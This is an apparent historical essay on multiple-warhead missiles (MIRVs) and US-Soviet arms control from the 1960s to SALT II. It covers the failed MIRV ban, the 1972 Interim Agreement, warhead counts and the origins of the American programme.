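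In a 1985 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, argued that MIRVs also helped the side that was attacked. He had a point, since 40 surviving missiles would carry 400 warheads instead of 40, enough to destroy any country's cities. But those warheads would not restore the victim's silos, and Michael Krepon, who wrote the retrospective, considers the gain in retaliatory power little comfort because the power to strike first also grew.

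The formula leaves out several difficulties. If a booster fails, all ten of its warheads are lost, so a careful attacker would aim warheads from two different missiles at each silo. The first explosion may also destroy or deflect the second warhead.

The value of p depends heavily on accuracy. A standard approximation is p = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²), where r is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo and c is the radius within which half the warheads land. When r is about 1.5 times c, p is about 0.8, and cutting c by a quarter raises it to 0.94. For early MIRV warheads, p was well below 0.8, but counting launchers did not stop the warheads from improving.

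Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, rejected this reasoning about silos. In a speech on 27 April 1970, quoted in *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), he said it ignored missile submarines and that early warning might let a country fire its missiles before the attack arrived, leaving the silos empty. The submarines were a good reason to doubt that anyone could win by striking first. Launching on warning is a worse answer, because a government would have to act within minutes on radar signals that might be false.

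### The failed MIRV ban

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses declassified American records to reconstruct how the American and Soviet governments failed to ban MIRVs. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968, partly with Soviet missile defences in mind. President Lyndon Johnson hoped to open arms talks that autumn, and the instructions for his delegation left room for a ban. Less than a week after the test, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start.

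The time for a ban was short because only tests were easy to monitor. Satellites could see silos but not the warheads inside them. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department memorandum, concluded that checking a ban on deployment would take random inspections of the warheads on missiles in service, which the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse. Tests were easier to monitor because a missile flies thousands of kilometres in the open, where radars can follow its separate warheads.

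Spiers therefore proposed to ban flight tests of all multiple warheads, including unguided clusters, as well as tests of warheads that could manoeuvre and of devices for getting through missile defences inside the atmosphere. Each side would announce its remaining missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges. These broad rules would make it harder to perfect a MIRV while claiming to test something else.

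By June 1969 the United States had conducted seven MIRV flight tests of its land-based missile and planned 21 more over the next year. In April, Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, had urged President Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, advised against it, arguing that a pause would limit the president's options.

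Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, wanted to go further. His "Stop Where We Are" plan would have frozen missile launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. Smith warned that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency forecast that by 1978 the Soviet SS-9, a very large ICBM, could carry eight MIRV warheads, so 400 of these missiles could aim 3,200 warheads at America's Minuteman silos.

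Some of Kissinger's staff liked the plan, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that a pause in testing would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon did not let Smith present the plan. When the talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, neither delegation raised MIRVs. Smith thought the Soviets may have expected Congress and the public to force the Americans to bring them up.

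On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution, sponsored by Brooke, that urged Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of all strategic weapons. Nixon's order on the American position for the next round of talks, in Vienna, is dated 10 April in a list at the Nixon Library. His delegation's offer there included a MIRV ban, and the Soviet Union proposed its own ban in response.

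| | American offer, April 1970 | Soviet offer, April 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each government's proposal allowed what that government most wanted to do. Under the American terms, the United States, whose tests were nearly finished, could have kept making MIRVs and stored them for quick installation. The Soviet Union could not have tested its own, and would have had to admit inspectors to its missile bases. Under the Soviet terms, Soviet engineers could have caught up through testing while the Americans set their MIRVs aside, and nobody could have checked what went on inside the factories.

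There is strong evidence that the White House wanted the Soviet Union to reject its proposed MIRV ban. According to Kieninger, Kissinger insisted on inspection and left production out of the ban because he knew the Soviet Union would not accept those terms. Krepon argues that hard-liners in Washington and Moscow arranged the exchange of proposals to avoid a ban. The evidence about Moscow is weaker because the documents he cites are American.

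John McCloy, chairman of a committee that advised the president on arms control, thought agreement was still possible. In a letter of 1 December 1970, which Kissinger (1970) answered on Nixon's behalf, McCloy pointed out that the United States had never offered a ban on flight tests without inspection, and that the Soviet Union had never refused such a ban combined with the production ban it had asked for. He suggested combining the two bans and, while the governments talked, having the Americans stop deploying MIRVs and the Soviets stop testing them.

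McCloy's committee doubted the value of inspection and was confident the United States could detect Soviet tests without it. It also warned that Soviet MIRVs would endanger the whole Minuteman force. The United States would then have to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacements, rely on bombers and submarines alone, or adopt a hazardous policy of launching on warning.

Kissinger replied on 24 December that Soviet negotiators had been coy when the Americans sounded them out, and that the Soviet MIRV programme had progressed and deployment might already have begun. In fact the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs until 1974. The first American MIRVs, on Minuteman III missiles, had entered service in June 1970.

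By then the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse a test ban. Spiers had noted in March that the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence, so a ban would have stopped the Soviets from catching up. The best chance for a ban was probably in 1968 or 1969, when the Americans would still have given up part of their lead by stopping tests. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a tight limit on missile defences and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

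### The Interim Agreement of 1972

Without a MIRV ban, the negotiators returned to limiting launchers. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, bars both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but gives no ICBM totals. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, counts 1,054 ICBM launchers for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Other historians' figures differ slightly.

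| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, in service or being built in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers allowed if older launchers are scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Warheads | No limit | No limit |

The United States could exceed 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union 740, only by scrapping an equal number of old submarine launchers or of ICBM launchers of types deployed before 1964. The United States, for example, could have exchanged its 54 large Titan II missiles for 54 submarine tubes. Such exchanges did not change a country's total, which was 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

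Each country would check the other by *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other methods it could use without entering the other's territory. The parties promised not to interfere with these methods or deliberately hide launchers from them. Launchers suited such checks because a silo takes many months to dig and a submarine takes years to build.

The agreement also had a few rules on quality. A country could not convert a launcher for a light ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM, but the Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition of "heavy". The Americans announced their own, counting as heavy any missile significantly larger than the biggest light ICBM already in service. This definition did not bind the Soviet Union, which later put a new missile, the SS-19, into silos built for the much smaller SS-11. The SS-19 had roughly three times the SS-11's *throw-weight*,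 the weight of warheads, guidance and other payload that a missile can deliver.

The parties also agreed not to enlarge silos significantly, and took this to mean an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent in their dimensions. A silo made 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would have 52 percent more volume.

Article IV allowed each country to modernize and replace its missiles, so both could install MIRVs freely. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many as the Soviet Union. It also did not cover ICBMs on mobile launchers, because the Americans dropped their demand for a ban and said only that they would consider such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

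Because the agreement counted launchers, it looked worse for the United States than it was. Marshall Wright, who worked on relations with Congress, predicted that the public would ask why the Soviet Union could have more launchers. He thought the answer, that the Soviets were building missiles and the Americans were not, would convince only the most sophisticated 5 percent. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, listed another expected criticism, that the deal did nothing to reduce the offensive threats of the years ahead.

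The administration was counting on better technology. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He was confident that the United States would keep its lead in warheads while the agreement lasted, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

The parties meant the agreement to be temporary, with a term of five years. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action to allow time for further talks. The Americans added that if no fuller agreement followed within those five years, they might have grounds to withdraw from the treaty on missile defences signed the same day.

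### Warheads from 1969 to 1980

By 1978 the United States had finished the MIRV programme planned for its existing launchers. The figures below are approximate. Each Polaris missile counts as one warhead because its three warheads could attack only one target.

| American missile | Launchers in 1978 | Separate targets per missile | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
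| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris A-3 (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

On the same basis, the 1,710 launchers could attack 1,710 targets before the first MIRVs arrived in 1970. The number of targets they could attack grew by a factor of 4.25 in eight years, or about 20 percent a year, while the number of launchers stayed the same. Spiers forecast in 1970 that the United States would have more than 7,000 warheads by 1976, which was very nearly right.

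Explosive power did not grow as fast as the number of warheads. A Poseidon missile typically carried ten warheads of about 40 kilotons each, compared with three of 200 kilotons on the Polaris it replaced, so total yield per missile fell by a third. Poseidon's warheads were too small and inaccurate to be much use against silos, but they could hit many more airfields, ports and factories. The exchange arithmetic applied more to the ICBMs, which were more accurate and carried larger warheads.

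Official American counts of each country's strategic warheads also include the weapons on bombers. The rounded totals below follow those counts, though published estimates differ by several hundred warheads or more in some years.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | 4,200 | 1,400 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| 1977 | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

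In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States had about 5,900 warheads on its missiles and the Soviet Union 3,700. His Soviet figure was well above the official count for that year, perhaps because he counted each warhead in a cluster separately.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some American intelligence analysts projected that it would reach 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but the actual number never passed 7,000.

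The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, replaced the SS-9 in about 300 heavy-missile silos and eventually carried ten warheads. These silos made up less than a fifth of Soviet ICBM launchers under the 1972 freeze, but their missiles could carry about 3,000 warheads. That was nearly three for every American silo and close to the number Smith's agency had forecast in 1969.

The freeze still restrained the Soviet Union. According to Krepon, the Soviets were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the negotiations, while the United States had no plans for more launchers. If the Soviets had added 250 launchers a year for the five years of the agreement, they would have had 1,250 more, each of which could later have received MIRVs. They might have slowed down anyway, since they had passed the American total. But they did scrap about 210 old ICBM launchers as new submarines entered service,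 although around forty of these were behind schedule in 1976. Cameron adds that Nixon had little chance of a better bargain because Congress was unwilling to pay for many new American weapons.

### Kissinger's regret

By early 1973 Kissinger had begun to worry about the weapons the agreement had not limited. In March he told Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation to the next round of talks, that equal numbers of MIRVs would not help the United States, because they would make it "a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles. Brezhnev flatly refused the proposal, which would have let the United States keep the ones it already had. That August Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to put it forward.

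In November 1974 Brezhnev and Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, provisionally agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, far more than either then had. Kissinger told reporters afterwards, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

Krepon thinks this lacked candour, because everyone involved knew what would follow. The records support him. Smith's agency had predicted the threat to Minuteman in 1969, and when American intelligence found signs of a Soviet MIRV programme that June, Kissinger called them a "massive problem" for his efforts to prevent a MIRV ban.

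Kissinger was right in 1972, however, that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement. In 1977 the United States still had about twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but most of the American ones were on submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union was ahead by 1980 in ICBM warheads, the ones best able to destroy silos, with about 5,000 to America's 2,150.

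## Why the United States built MIRVs

When Nixon took office in January 1969, American engineers had been working on MIRVs for about six years and had begun flight-testing them. Historians and former officials disagree about why the programme had got that far. Some point to the technology itself or to bargaining inside the Pentagon, others to fear of Soviet missile defences or a wish to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The cause matters for arms control because each explanation implies a different deadline for governments to agree on a limit.

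### From satellite launchers to Minuteman III

Engineers thought of putting several warheads on one missile well before they could steer them to separate targets. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a declassified history from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, dates the idea to the mid-1950s. Engineers at Convair, which built the Atlas missile, considered it in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite that October, the Office of the Secretary of Defense set up the Bradley Committee to study whether missile designers should worry about Soviet defences. The committee concluded in early 1958 that they should, and suggested that several warheads on each missile would overload a defence and use up its interceptors.

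The Navy acted on this first. In August 1959 its Re-entry Body Committee chose a cluster of warheads for the Polaris A-3 missile. The committee expected that by 1963–65 Soviet defences would be able to destroy a significant share of incoming warheads.

The technology for steering warheads separately came from the space programme. In April 1960 the United States first flew Able-Star, an upper rocket stage whose engine could stop and restart in orbit. Two months later an Able-Star carried two satellites, which a spring pushed apart at about half a metre per second. On a missile, a push that small would move a warhead less than three kilometres. Transtage, the upper stage of the Titan III rocket, could fire its engines between releases, as does the bus, the stage that carries and releases a MIRV missile's warheads. In June 1966 Transtage placed eight communications satellites in eight different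 orbits.

The Air Force took longer to give up single warheads. Its Ballistic Systems Division, which developed its missiles, was studying clusters of warheads by 1961. But in August 1962 the plan for Minuteman's new re-entry vehicle, the Mark 12, called for one warhead per missile, in a light or a heavy version. That December the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's senior research official, interrupted the bidding and ordered a lighter version that could fly in a cluster. At about the same time, several people independently came up with the idea of the MIRV bus.

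In the spring of 1965 the director and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, agreed to fund a MIRV for Minuteman II. The missile was so small that planners settled for two warheads. One of its engine makers had spent years trying to sell the Air Force a wider third stage, and in March 1966 the Pentagon approved Minuteman III, which used one and had room for three warheads. In early test flights, some of the re-entry vehicles spun so fast that they broke up in the atmosphere. The first ten Minuteman IIIs entered service in June 1970, and the Navy's Poseidon followed in 1971.

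### Technological momentum

Herbert York, a physicist who had been Livermore's first director and then the first Director of Defense Research and Engineering, later wrote *The Origins of MIRV* (1973) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In its summary of the study, SIPRI calls the momentum of weapon technology a crucial problem for disarmament. It says political leaders can generally stop a weapon at any stage if they are strong enough to resist pressure at home, but MIRV was so closely tied to the arms race that it might be very difficult to control without slowing the race as a whole.

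McNamara had made a similar complaint in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which any weapon that works well creates pressure to buy more of it than the country needs. He also announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence, which he had long resisted. He did not mention that he had approved MIRVs two years earlier.

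The programme's origins give this view some support. Nobody designed Able-Star or Transtage for missiles, but together they supplied much of what a MIRV needed. Several people had the same idea within months of each other, which also suggests that the technology was ready. The third stage of Minuteman III began as a product that a contractor was trying to sell.

Technical readiness did not decide which weapons were built, though. Ruchonnet points out that by 1961 the Pentagon knew of many ways to get past missile defences and had funded only one, the Navy's cluster. The theory also has trouble explaining the limit on Minuteman. The missile was reliable and already in production, and the Air Force wanted many more. Momentum should have forced McNamara to give in, but he stopped at 1,000.

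### What each office wanted

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had popularized the view that government decisions often result from bargaining among officials who each face a different problem. Greenwood (1975), in *Making the MIRV*, examined the programme from inside the Pentagon. *Learning from History* (1979), a review article on the Atlas, Polaris and MIRV programmes, notes that Greenwood kept the full documentation of his interviews in files, which makes his account harder to check. But other evidence, including the Livermore history, supports his most surprising claim, that much of the military did not want MIRVs.

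Generals Curtis LeMay and John McConnell, successive Air Force chiefs of staff, preferred large warheads. Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, did not want to rely on a complicated device to hit its targets. Some officers feared that money spent on missiles would come out of the bomber budget. The Air Staff also worried that the Air Force would find it harder to argue for more missiles if each one could carry several warheads.

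Greenwood wrote that the rest of the Air Force, outside the office that developed missiles, "had to be brought along or bought off" (quoted by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long in a chapter for the Stimson Center). McNamara's office applied steady pressure. To satisfy the officers who wanted large explosions, it also agreed to fund the Mark 17, a warhead of several megatons. By the time the Pentagon cancelled the Mark 17 in January 1968, the Air Force had committed itself to MIRVs.

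Most naval officers regarded missile submarines as a distraction from fighting at sea, and feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding. Paul Nitze, the navy secretary, had to bring in outside pressure to get it approved. Civilian officials and a group of naval planners then wanted Poseidon to carry three Mark 17s for use against silos. The Special Projects office, which built the Navy's missiles, opposed this because it wanted neither another fight with the Air Force over nuclear missions nor a warhead programme it could not control. It commissioned a study which found that much smaller warheads could do as well against moderately hard targets if they were accurate enough. Small warheads, up to fourteen on a missile, would also get past defences more easily. Special Projects won, so the Navy's MIRV carried small warheads instead of the Mark 17s its civilian supporters had wanted.

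McNamara wanted MIRVs for a third purpose, to avoid buying more missiles. The list of Soviet targets was growing, and the Air Force could use it to justify a larger force. MIRVs let him cover the list with the missiles he had, which weakened the case for more, as some officers had feared. Putting the Minuteman III warheads on single-warhead missiles would have required 1,100 more silos.

Bargaining explains this better than momentum does, because it explains why one working weapon was chosen over another. It also shows that substitution can happen without a treaty. McNamara's ceiling capped the number of launchers, and once the Air Force saw that its case for more launchers was hopeless, it turned to MIRVs as the only way left to add warheads. The SALT I freeze therefore cannot have caused the American MIRV programme, because it continued a limit that the United States had set for itself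 earlier and that had already pushed designers towards more warheads.

### Soviet missile defences

In public, officials usually explained MIRVs as an answer to Soviet missile defences. They had reason to worry, because in October 1961 the Soviet Union tested nuclear explosions at high altitude and its defence minister told a Communist Party congress that the country had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight.

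American planners knew very little about the system behind this claim, so they assumed it resembled their own. A panel of the president's science advisers said in 1961 that it had based its model of the Soviet defence on Nike-Zeus, an American design. The Pentagon was then declining to deploy Nike-Zeus, partly because an attacker could overwhelm it with decoys or extra warheads. In January 1965, a few months before McNamara funded MIRVs, an American projection put the largest plausible Soviet defence at 2,000 long-range interceptors by 1971 and 8,000 short-range ones by 1975. The Soviet Union deployed 64 launchers, all of them around Moscow.

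Decoys might have countered the threat without adding real warheads. The Air Force worked on them for years but never made one that matched a warhead closely enough at low altitude, and Minuteman III entered service without them. A study in August 1963 had already found that extra warheads were the better use of a missile's payload unless the defence could shoot at many hundreds or even thousands of objects. The choice mattered for arms control because a missile full of decoys could get a warhead through to Moscow but could not attack two silos at once, whereas extra warheads could do both.

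In 1969 John Foster, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, told Congress that MIRV was a hedge. He said in testimony quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?* that the United States could reconsider it in arms talks if the Soviet Union turned out not to be protecting its cities. In May 1972 the two countries came close to meeting this condition when they signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each 200 interceptors at two sites. Two Poseidon submarines, each with sixteen missiles carrying ten warheads, could launch 320 warheads, more than enough to exhaust the interceptors the treaty allowed the Soviet Union. The United States still fitted Poseidon to 31 submarines and finished deploying Minuteman III.

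Either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice, while MIRVs took years to build. A cautious planner could therefore justify keeping the design and a modest number of missiles, but it is hard to see how this justifies more than 6,000 MIRV warheads. The Soviet Union also went ahead with its own MIRVs, although the treaty had just limited American defences.

Ruchonnet concluded that the United States would probably have adopted MIRVs for either of two reasons alone, to get past defences or to hit more targets. He wrote from a laboratory that designed the warheads and called the programme fully justified, but his conclusion about the two reasons fits what happened in 1972, when the first largely disappeared and the second remained. Potter (1977) found that supporters also defended MIRV as useful in the domestic fight over missile defence and as a bargaining chip, but rarely disputed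 the main objection, that it threatened the other side's missiles.

The remaining explanations all predict that the programme would continue after the treaty, so its survival does not show which is right. Momentum could have carried it on without its original purpose, because the designs were finished and the production lines were open. Bureaucratic politics could have done the same, since by 1972 both services had built their plans around MIRVs. The government would also have kept MIRVs if it had wanted to attack Soviet silos all along.

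### Attacking Soviet silos

In their Stimson Center chapter, Green and Long defend that last theory, arguing that international competition, more than domestic politics, drove the United States to seek *counterforce*, the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons. Officials thought a favourable nuclear balance would restrain Soviet diplomacy, reassure allies and perhaps limit the damage if war came. In Green and Long's view, the United States left MIRVs out of SALT I to offset the Soviet lead in launchers.

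Nixon agreed with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that he would favour a first-strike capability if it were technically and financially feasible. Under official guidance in 1974, planners were to aim at least one warhead at every Soviet ICBM site if the United States attacked before its own forces were damaged. Kissinger observed privately that only the United States could gain from striking first, because most of the Soviet force was on land.

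But all of this evidence dates from 1969 or later, after the Pentagon had chosen MIRVs. Records from the early 1960s suggest a different explanation. A target study for the Air Force in January 1964 treated every known Soviet missile site as soft (unprotected against blast), and planners did not know exactly where most of the sites were. The main measure of Minuteman's effectiveness that year was its ability to hit the 222 largest Soviet cities.

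The first MIRVs were also poor weapons against silos. Minuteman III carried three 170-kiloton warheads in place of Minuteman II's single 1.2-megaton warhead, and it was only slightly more accurate. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so each new warhead had to land about twice as close to have the same chance of destroying one. Suppose that a Minuteman II had an even chance of destroying a silo. If one warhead is aimed at each silo, the approximation for accuracy used earlier gives these results for the later missiles:

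| Missile | Warheads | Chance that each destroys its silo | Average silos destroyed per missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman II | 1 of 1.2 megatons | 50% | 0.50 |
| Minuteman III in 1970 | 3 of 170 kilotons | 17% | 0.52 |
| The same, with accuracy doubled | 3 of 170 kilotons | 53% | 1.59 |
| The same, with new warheads as well | 3 of 330 kilotons | 69% | 2.07 |

The starting figure of 50 percent is only an illustration, and missiles that fail in flight would lower every row, but the pattern does not depend much on that figure. MIRVs tripled the number of cities or airfields a Minuteman could hit but at first did little for attacks on silos. The gain against silos came when the Pentagon replaced the guidance system in the 1970s and put larger warheads on 300 of the missiles by the end of the decade. So Green and Long explain the upgrades of the 1970s much better than the decision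 of 1965.

Counterforce was also a consideration in the earlier decision. McNamara said that MIRVs would preserve some ability to attack Soviet forces, and he publicly described a role for Poseidon against hardened targets. A Pentagon study from the time forecast that better guidance could let Minuteman's MIRVs destroy such targets by the early 1970s. Officials in 1965 therefore knew that MIRVs could become effective counterforce weapons, even if they had other reasons for wanting them.

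Green later extended the argument in a book, *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). He worked through some 20,000 pages of American records for it, according to Fiona Cunningham's review in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021). Green concludes that leaders used arms control to shift the race from numbers of weapons, which Congress was reluctant to fund, to quality, where the United States was ahead. He found little sign that the military had defeated arms control or forced counterforce on civilians. Charles Glaser, another reviewer, thinks Green still underestimates the services' influence. Archives may not settle this, since a president who expects the Joint Chiefs to object can drop an idea before anyone writes it down.

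### Who kept accuracy improving

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, attributes the growth in accuracy that made MIRVs dangerous to silos to institutional support, although it looks like a good example of momentum. In his view, a technology follows a steady path only while institutions keep paying for it, training people in it and expecting it to continue. The expectation partly fulfils itself, because engineers and officials plan around the next improvement. He pointed to airliners, which used related guidance instruments. Once the instruments were good enough for crossing an ocean, their makers competed on cost and reliability, and accuracy stopped improving much.

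Poseidon gives the argument some support. Special Projects had planned to make the missile much more accurate by sighting on a star to correct its course. Members of Congress who opposed counterforce pressed Nixon to disavow it publicly, and he dropped the plan. Accuracy improved again when the Pentagon wanted it to. For the next missile, Trident I, civilian officials demanded the same accuracy at 4,000 nautical miles that Poseidon had at 2,000. They presented this as a range requirement, but meeting it would also make the missile much more accurate at shorter distances, and Special Projects had to adopt star sighting.

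### How late a limit could have come

If the MIRV was a product of technological momentum, a limit had to come very early. Potter reports that a group of scientists foresaw the danger to silos in 1962, but that no significant opposition appeared until 1965. Even a government that accepted the scientists' argument in 1962 would have struggled to write a ban, because the parts were also useful for launching satellites. On this view, the first step it could have banned without stopping space flight was testing warheads on separate paths, which the United States began in August 1968.

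If the bureaucratic account is right, the best time to stop MIRVs was around 1964. The Air Force was still divided and the Navy reluctant, so a defense secretary who opposed MIRVs would have had generals on his side, though they would probably have wanted more missiles in return. After McNamara won the services over, cancelling the programme meant taking something away from them. By 1969, according to Krepon, Nixon and Kissinger expected fierce opposition in the Pentagon and Congress if they gave it up. McNamara's ceiling on launchers also made MIRVs more attractive, which suggests that a launcher cap and a MIRV ban needed to be introduced together.

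If Soviet defences were the cause, the two governments needed to limit defences before the Americans finished developing a weapon to overcome them. At a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to give up missile defences, and mentioned American plans for MIRVs as one reason they would fail. Kosygin saw nothing wrong with defending his country. If he had agreed, the Pentagon would have lost its main public argument for MIRVs fourteen months before their first flight. The ABM Treaty came nearly four years after that flight, and two years after Minuteman III entered service.

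A desire for counterforce sets no technical deadline for agreeing on a limit. The United States would accept a limit when it no longer expected to stay ahead, as Kissinger began to do in 1973, but by then the Soviet Union wanted to catch up. MacKenzie's argument gives more hope for late limits, provided they stop development as well as the finished weapon. Nixon's decision on Poseidon held back one improvement that way for several years, but it was one president's promise, and the officials who wanted greater accuracy stayed in their jobs.

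## Counting warheads instead of launchers, from SALT II to the end of New START

When American and Soviet negotiators began a second round of talks in November 1972, the United States had been deploying MIRVs for more than two years, and it was too late to stop them. The negotiators could still limit the number of MIRVs if they found a way to count warheads that were not visible to satellites.

Over the next four decades the two countries tried three ways of counting. In SALT II (1979) they counted launchers, with separate limits for those that could fire missiles with MIRVs. In START I (1991) they assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and added those up. In New START (2010) they counted the warheads actually on each missile and let inspectors check.

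### SALT II's four ceilings

Besides the limit of 1,320 on MIRV missiles, Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok to cap each country's missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the talks then stalled over cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, known in the West as Backfire, which the Soviets did not want to count as a long-range weapon. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration proposed deeper cuts and tighter limits on the quality of weapons, but the Soviets refused. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

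The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets four ceilings, each covering part of what the previous one covers. These totals come from figures the two governments agreed on for their forces as of 1 November 1978.

| What the ceiling covers | Ceiling | United States, 1978 | Soviet Union, 1978 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
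| All ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRV missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRV missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Launchers of MIRV ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 576 |

A country could give up land-based MIRV missiles to have more on submarines, or give up missiles to arm more bombers, but it could not do the reverse once it reached the ceilings. This steered countries towards weapons less suited to a surprise attack, because submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to threaten silos and bombers take hours to arrive.

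The MIRV ceilings were also well above what either country had. The Soviet Union could add 244 land-based MIRV launchers. If it filled its 820 with 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six, it would have 6,152 warheads to aim at 1,054 American silos. The treaty required cuts only in the overall total of launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union had to cut about 250 and the United States 34, far fewer than the number of old B-52s it had in storage.

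During the negotiations Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted a separate ceiling on MIRV missiles but wanted 1,250 where Carter had proposed 1,200. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he called the difference very small. It was only fifty launchers, but fifty missiles with ten warheads each carry 500 warheads.

### Judging a missile by its tests

To apply these ceilings, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs. The negotiators relied on flight tests, which radars could follow. If a country had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRV missile, even if the type had also flown with one warhead. If a launcher had held or fired a MIRV missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher.

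The rule worked only if observers could tell one type of launcher from another. At Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had SS-19s in some silos and older SS-11s, which did not have MIRVs, in others that looked much the same. Carter argued that nobody could be sure which was which, so all of the silos, including any that held SS-11s, should count against the 820 launchers allowed for MIRV missiles. The Soviets eventually agreed, and the treaty names both places.

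The United States had a similar ambiguity, because its single-warhead Minuteman IIs sat in silos much like those of the Minuteman III. The agreed figures nevertheless included only the 550 Minuteman III silos. Both countries promised that launchers built or converted later would have visible differences, but they exempted work already under way.

The Soviet Union also gave up a missile, the SS-16, to make counting easier. The SS-16 appeared to share parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty, and the Americans feared they could not tell deployments of the two apart. The Soviets agreed not to produce the SS-16's third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle.

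### Caps on warheads per missile

Under SALT II, a launcher counted the same whether its missile carried three warheads or thirty, so the treaty also capped the number of warheads per missile. Neither country could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than it had already flight-tested on that type. Submarine missiles could carry at most fourteen, the highest number either side had tested.

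| Missile | Country | Most warheads tested by May 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman III (ICBM) | United States | 7 |
| Poseidon (SLBM) | United States | 14 |
| Trident I (SLBM) | United States | 7 |
| SS-17 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 4 |
| SS-19 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 6 |
| SS-18 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (SLBM) | Soviet Union | 7 |

The United States had never deployed more than three warheads on a Minuteman III, and it promised not to test or deploy more during the treaty's term.

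The SALT II negotiators tried to stop each side from preparing its missiles to carry more warheads. Engineers could have rehearsed an eleventh release with only ten warheads on the bus, the stage that aims and releases them. The treaty therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test as well as the number of warheads. If an existing type of ICBM carried a single warhead and could aim it, the warhead also had to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Without this rule, a country could have tested a large missile with one small warhead and kept room for several more.

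The cap of ten warheads on each SS-18 was probably the treaty's most valuable limit for the United States. American officials thought the missile was large enough to carry 20 or 30. The 308 SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads under the cap and would have carried 9,240 with 30 each.

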